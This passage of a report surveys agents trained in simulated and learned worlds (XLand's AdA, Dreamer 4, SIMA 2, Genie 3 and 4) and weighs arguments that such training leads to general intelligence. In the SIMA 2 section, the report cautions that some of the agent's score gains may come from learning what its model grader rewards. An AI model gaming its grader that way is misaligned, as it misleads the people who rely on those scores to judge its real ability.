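In one test, the agent had to reach a platform that had no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform's edge, then froze the slab with a gadget and walked up it. The researchers acknowledge that it may have been looking for a ramp, or may throw things whenever it is stuck.

### AdA

The XLand agent always knew how its world worked. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules that the agent might have to discover. In one game, for example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The new agent, AdA, got several tries of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. It kept its memory from one try to the next, but its network did not change during the test, so any improvement came from what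 it had just found out.

AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. An archive stored the tasks on which its performance seemed furthest below what it could achieve. Given extra tries at 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, it improved more than 80% of the time. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

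The generator can produce more than 10^40 tasks, but that figure is a poor measure of variety. Suppose a world has 12 kinds of object, and each rule makes one kind appear when two objects meet. There are 78 possible pairs, counting two of the same kind, and 12 possible results, so there are 936 possible rules. Choosing ten of them gives more than 10^23 different games, all about pushing objects together. AdA's failures are consistent with this limited variety. People could solve a task in which one object had to be used as a tool to move another, but AdA could not, and the Adaptive Agents Team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

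### Practicing inside a prediction

Someone had to program XLand's physics, but Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, is a learned world model. It is like the models researchers use to test robot arms, but it can generate almost any scene a user describes. It produces 24 images a second, basing each one on the description, the earlier images and the user's latest action (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). It has no 3D map of the scene, but if a user looks away from a tree and then back, the tree is still there because the model can refer to images from up to a minute ago. A user can also type in a change of weather or a new character while exploring.

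When a world model generates video, small errors tend to build up because each frame is based partly on earlier ones. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe how they limited this in Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its world model learns by receiving video frames mixed with random noise and recovering the originals. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four steps. It also adds a little noise to the earlier frames, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in the frames it has generated.

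Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft without playing it. Its world model first learned from recordings how the game responds to a mouse and keyboard. A policy then learned to imitate the recorded players, and finally practiced by reinforcement learning inside the world model. In the actual game, Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 actions, after learning only from recordings. This shows that practice in a learned simulator can carry over to the environment it simulates, at least when that environment is a computer game with consistent rules, but it doesn't show that the agent succeeds reliably.

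Hafner and colleagues consider broader models such as Genie 3 less useful for training because these models "still struggle to learn the precise physics of object interactions". Dreamer 4's world model was more precise, but it covered only one game.

### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 is a single agent for many virtual worlds. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a small Gemini model on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments. SIMA 2 receives the screen image and controls the keyboard and mouse. In the games it had trained on, its success rate was about twice that of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and close to that of experienced human players.

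The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on: Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. Its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both. In Minecraft it completed 26 of 50 types of task, compared with two for SIMA 1. First-time players succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. The SIMA Team believes SIMA 2 is approaching beginner level, but warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people tended to run out of time while agents tended to explore badly. People also stopped being beginners after two or three tasks.

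SIMA 2 could also navigate to specific places in realistic landscapes and towns generated by Genie 3, although it had trained only on games and research environments. The team reports examples but no success rate.

The game training was essential, since two Gemini models without it succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments. But it also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by 15% on a mathematics test and almost 20% on a science test. The drop in science is large for an agent that is supposed to be general, although the team calls the regression minor.

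SIMA 2 can also practice without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, another scores videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trains on the results. On a fixed list of ASKA tasks, its scores rose over several rounds until it passed 50, the threshold for success, on every task. The scores came from the same kind of grader that guided the training, so part of the gain could come from SIMA 2 learning what the grader rewards.

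### Genie 4

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced Genie 4 on October 27 in *Genie 4* (2026). The model adds sound and more natural human movement. According to 喻 (2026), in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*, its scenes stay consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3's. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives a limit of around a minute for continuous interaction. By either figure, an agent would have time for at most one game of XLand, which lasts two minutes.

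In a demonstration, the world model Genie 4 generates a video of the humanoid robot Apollo playing a board game. Gemini 4 Argon divides the task into steps and sends them as captions to Genie 4, which generates both the board and the robot's movements. The video shows what success might look like, but it doesn't test whether any policy could make a real Apollo move that way. 喻 reports that Diego Rivas, a DeepMind engineer, called Genie 4 an early technology whose eventual uses were still unclear.

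Narrower simulators provide better evidence that learned simulation can help real machines. For example, RoboWorld's rankings of policies for one type of robot arm almost exactly matched those from real trials, and Waymo can check its version of Genie 3 against data from its fleet.

### The case that such worlds lead to AGI

DeepMind presented Genie 2 (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) as a source of unlimited training environments for "future general agents". Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models a key stepping stone to AGI because agents can train in them on an unlimited curriculum. The idea is that no specialized trick works in every world, so an agent that trains in enough different worlds has to learn general methods. The SIMA Team adds that agents and world models could improve each other.

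In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that high-quality human data is running out. They say agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. They propose basing rewards on measurable effects, such as a user's sleep and heart rate for a health assistant. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more.

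This argument is weaker when applied to generated worlds. AlphaProof could go beyond its human examples because a proof checker determined which of its attempts were valid. In Genie 3, a neural network trained on videos and games predicts the results of an agent's actions, and the agent learns from those predictions even when they are wrong.

### What a learned simulator leaves out

Suppose an agent trains only inside a world model, and the model learned only from recordings. Everything the agent has learned about the world must then have come through the recordings. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, such a chain can't add information:

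I(world; agent) ≤ I(world; recordings)

Here I(A; B) is the amount of information that B contains about A. If no recording gives any clue to how a new type of battery behaves when punctured, no amount of practice in the model will reveal it. Anything designers build in by hand counts as part of the recordings for this purpose.

The inequality limits what an agent can know about the world, but not how skillfully it can use that knowledge. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet AlphaGo Zero learned from them to play better than any person. By practicing in its world model, Dreamer 4 likewise improved on the players it had imitated. An agent can therefore gain new skills by practicing in a learned simulator, if the recordings used to train the simulator cover the relevant mechanics.

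Khurram Javed and Sutton raise a different difficulty in their 2024 paper *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent, so an agent can't store the right response to every situation, however long it trains. It has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

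For example, suppose a delivery robot can remember the layouts of 10 buildings, and each week its owner sends it to one of 1,000 buildings, chosen at random. If the robot stops learning before it leaves the factory, it will know the right layout 1% of the time. If it can learn a new layout in a day and discard an old one, it will know the right one at least six days out of seven. Javed and Sutton don't expect faster computers to solve this problem, because better sensors would give agents more to take in, and the world would contain other agents running on those faster computers.

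A simulator can't be as large as the world either, because the computer that runs it is only a small part of it. An agent could master everything in its simulator and still need to keep learning afterwards. AdA could keep learning only briefly, since its memory covered about 1,800 steps, or four minutes. But the agent doesn't necessarily have to do all the learning itself. Waymo finds faults on the road and corrects them in new versions of its software, which has worked well for one job in selected cities. A general system would need such corrections for every job it might do.

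### Testing agents in many unseen worlds

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) proposes testing AGI in ten simulated worlds that neither the system nor its developers know in advance. In one, the system might have to work out how to control a robot on Mars and build housing for astronauts. In another, it might have to use an alien body to produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. The system would face each world only once, and its score would depend on how efficiently it achieved its goals.

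The worlds would need some regularity, because under the "no free lunch" theorems all algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible optimization problem. An algorithm that assumes more about its world can learn faster where the assumptions hold, but does worse where they don't. Pfister and Jud therefore want the worlds to share as little else as possible, so that developers gain nothing by building in knowledge of our own.

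Ten worlds would be too few for a precise result. If a system's mean score over ten worlds were 0.5, the inequality used earlier for randomly drawn games would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.93 for its true average. The test might also measure the wrong ability, since a person might be helpless in a four-dimensional world and a system that did well there might still be unable to work in a kitchen. Pfister and Jud accept this because they don't think AGI should be tied to human tasks, but this report defines AGI by what people can do.

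Togelius and colleagues suggest a test much closer to human life. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, a system would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store without training on them, in about the playing time a person would need. Togelius and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers were "nowhere near solving" this. Playing these games takes human common sense, so success would be more relevant to AGI as defined here. But a language model may have learned from the many online guides to popular games. The SIMA Team chose ASKA partly because it had been available only since June 2024. The team's test was much easier than the proposed one, with short tasks from two games instead of a hundred games played to the end.

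### How much of the critics' argument survives

Training on many worlds is a good answer to premise 3, that a system may succeed by a method that works only in one simulated task. Memorized moves can't explain AdA's success on new tasks or SIMA 2's in Minecraft. Premise 5, that the research contributes little to other problems, also looks weak, because Waymo was using a version of Genie 3 within about six months of its announcement.

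These systems only partly address premise 1, that a designer fixes the task in advance. XLand's designers fixed the agent's senses and gadgets and told it the goal of each game. AdA had to discover rules but not goals. With SIMA 2, a model can choose the tasks, but people wrote the grading instructions.

Premise 4 was that a few simulated tasks cover too little of what a general intelligence must handle. More tasks help only if they add different kinds of problems. For example, even 10^40 XLand tasks include no cooking. Genie 3 and Genie 4 can generate a kitchen, but an agent in Genie 3 could do little in it besides move around.

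Premise 2, that most of the difficulty in the open world is working out what matters, is the hardest to answer with more simulation. Pfister and Jud argue that a robot can rehearse picking up a cup in a simulator only if its developers already know the relevant conditions. This is slightly too strict, because domain randomization lets a robot cope with a slippery cup even if nobody has measured the friction, though the developers still have to know that friction matters.
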